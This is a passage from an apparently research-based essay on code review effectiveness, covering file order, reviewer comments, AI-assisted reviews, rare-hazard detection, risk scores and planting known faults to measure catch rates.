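Fregnan and colleagues also tested whether a fault's position matters. They placed one faulty file first and another last, and randomly assigned which of the two came first for each person. One fault denied a discount to customers at a certain membership level. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. They report this as 64% lower odds of finding the fault in last place, which corresponds to a catch rate about 41% lower.

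The other fault was a missing `break` statement that overcharged British customers for shipping. When its file came first, 52% of people found it, compared with 43% when it came last, a smaller difference that could easily be chance. People had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most didn't think position had affected whether they found the faults.

The evidence from real projects is weaker. Fregnan and colleagues found that files shown later received fewer comments on GitHub, even after adjusting for the number of lines changed and whether the file was a test. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for later bug fixes in files from 330,343 pull requests. The share of files with a later fix rose only from 56.7% for files shown first to 61.5% for files shown thirtieth. Some of that rise may come from the size of the pull request,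 because only a large one has a thirtieth file. The measure is also crude, since it relies on words such as "fix" or "error" in the description of the next edit.

These studies concern files within one change. A reviewer working through a queue opens each change separately, perhaps hours apart, so attention may recover in between. If attention does fade over the queue, putting the riskiest changes first lets reviewers read them while most alert. The same reasoning supports showing the riskiest files first within a change, rather than listing files alphabetically as most review tools do.

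Reviewers may not follow the displayed order. In *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often starting with large edits or with files related to the change's description.

### Comments that help and comments that narrow the search

An explanation attached to a change could help a reviewer or distract them from other faults. Spadini and colleagues tested this by showing some developers an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug, then checking whether they found a second bug of the same kind and a third of a different kind.

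| Subject of the comment | Same kind found, with comment | Same kind found, without | Different kind found, with comment | Different kind found, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check for an empty (null) value | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Mishandled special case | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about null values made a large difference, because reviewers rarely check whether the values passed to a function are null. A comment about a kind of bug that reviewers already look for made no significant difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments work as reminders and don't distract people from other bugs. The claim that they work as reminders is well supported, but the claim that they don't distract is less certain. Of the people who saw the null-value comment, 67% found the other bug, compared with 82% of those who didn't see it.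 The experiment had too few participants to rule out that the comment distracted them.

Tufano and colleagues found that developers who started from a full AI review concentrated on the lines it mentioned. The developers completed 72 reviews, some from scratch and some starting from a review by GPT-4. The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them kept most of their points but found no more of the planted problems than those who worked alone. They also reported more minor issues and saved no time.

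In a third group, the supposed AI review listed every planted problem, and developers usually kept them all. Accurate pointers are therefore useful, but reviewers who receive an incomplete list may not search much beyond it. A single comment may remind reviewers to look for something, but they may assume that a list of nine issues is complete. GPT-4 is well behind current models, so a newer tool would probably leave fewer problems for people to find.

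### Why rare hazards may be harder to see

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

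If code review works the same way, a good ranker would also make people better at spotting hazards in the changes they read. In the running example, it raises the share of hazardous changes from 2% of all changes to 12% of those that people read. But some kinds of hazard could still be very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who finds several faulty permission checks a month might still overlook the one change a year that switches off an alarm.

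These figures may not apply to code. People in visual search experiments make hundreds of quick decisions about a target they could recognise at a glance. A code reviewer makes far fewer decisions, takes minutes over each, and may look straight at a faulty line without understanding it. Some misses in the laboratory are also hasty responses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A short delay between approval and landing would give code reviewers the same chance, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who never understood the fault.

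### What reviewers say they do

Surveys suggest that reviewers now look for different things in a change. In the study by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. Some interviewees worried less about small defects because they trusted AI review to remove them.

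This shift could lower the catch rate for some hazards. A reversed lock condition or a missing dose limit is a low-level fault in a change whose purpose may be sensible. If the AI reviewer misses the fault, a person who reads only for design is likely to miss it too. A team that divides the work this way should measure how often the AI reviewer catches severe faults, as well as how well it removes minor ones.

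Reviewers also decide whether to spend time on a change. The practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed didn't reject changes simply because AI had written them. But when a change lacked qualities they wanted, such as a clear purpose or a responsible owner, they were more likely to put it off, pass it to someone else, check it more strictly or reject it. A change at the top of the queue can therefore go unread because it is hard to review. Leaving it unread is safe if it can't land without approval, but not if it has already landed.

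Records of what reviewers do are hard to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. But they cite a study in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time. In their own data, agent-written changes got either more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the developer who started the agent was counted as a reviewer.

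Agarwal and colleagues used language models to sort the arguments in a sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, and built a theory of how agents affect review. Its main claim, which they present as something to test, is that the effect on software can be good or bad, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. The posts show what practitioners argue, and vocal early adopters and companies selling tools probably wrote a disproportionate share of them.

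### Showing or hiding the score

Tufano and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing an automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. A team could also withhold the risk score until then, so that a low score doesn't encourage skimming. If a second look after seeing the score adds 5 minutes to a 25-minute review, reviewers get through about 83 changes a week instead of 100, and the changes they review contain about 11 hazards instead of 12. They would have to catch about 55% of those hazards, up from 50%, to catch as many as before.

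Hiding the risk score achieves little if the queue is in strict order, because reviewers can see that the first change is ranked riskiest. Meta and Vercel have shown warnings on high-risk changes, but their results don't isolate the effect of the warnings.

The evidence better supports giving reviewers a reason than showing them a score. The experiment by Spadini and colleagues suggests that naming an easily forgotten kind of fault helps people find it. Results from Tufano and colleagues suggest that pointing to exact lines carries a risk. A reasonable compromise might be to say "this change may weaken an access check" first and show the suspected lines later, although neither experiment tested this.

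### Shuffling the queue and taking breaks

Shuffling changes within a band of similar risk would hide their exact rank and prevent the same kinds of change from always coming last. But if reviewers get tired, they could miss more hazards. Suppose 100 changes contain 12 hazards, 9 of them in the top 50 places, and reviewers catch 60% of hazards in the first half of their reading and 40% in the second. On average, they would catch 6.6 hazards in ranked order and 6.0 if the team shuffled all 100 changes. Shuffling within narrower bands would reduce the loss. Shuffling would also let the team measure fatigue, because chance would determine which changes people read late. So far, these effects are theoretical.

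The case for shorter sessions is also indirect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Their study doesn't establish how long a code review session should be. It is probably better to take breaks between changes than during one, since in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, people who reported more interruptions were less likely to find the null-value fault.

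*Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) proposes other aids for tired reviewers, such as a structured form for comments and a guide from the author to discourage skipping files. Eight people tried the prototypes, which is enough to find design problems but not to show that reviewers catch more faults with them.

### Mixing in changes with known answers

A team can add changes from its random audit to the queue without marking them, so that reviewers don't skim them because of their low scores. It can also add old changes that experts have already identified as hazardous, to measure the catch rate directly. If the team adds five of these a week and reviewers catch 25 of 50 over ten weeks, the catch rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 64%. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted hazardous changes, and the system must prevent those changes from being merged.

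Planting known hazards might also keep reviewers alert. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added extra displays with a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms.

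In a second experiment, people looked for two different letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Planted permission faults might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a deleted alarm. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments in which the only remedy that worked was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

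### Choosing someone who knows the code

Neither Fregnan and colleagues nor Tufano and colleagues found that years of experience significantly predicted who would spot the planted faults. But all their participants were reading unfamiliar code, so the experiments didn't test whether knowing a particular system helps.

Meta's trials of reviewer selection come closer to testing this, but they didn't measure catch rates. A team that plants known hazards could measure them by randomly sending some hazards to engineers who work on the affected code and others to engineers who don't. If the first group catches 70% and the second 40%, it may be worth letting a high-risk change wait a day for someone who works on that code, provided it can't land in the meantime.
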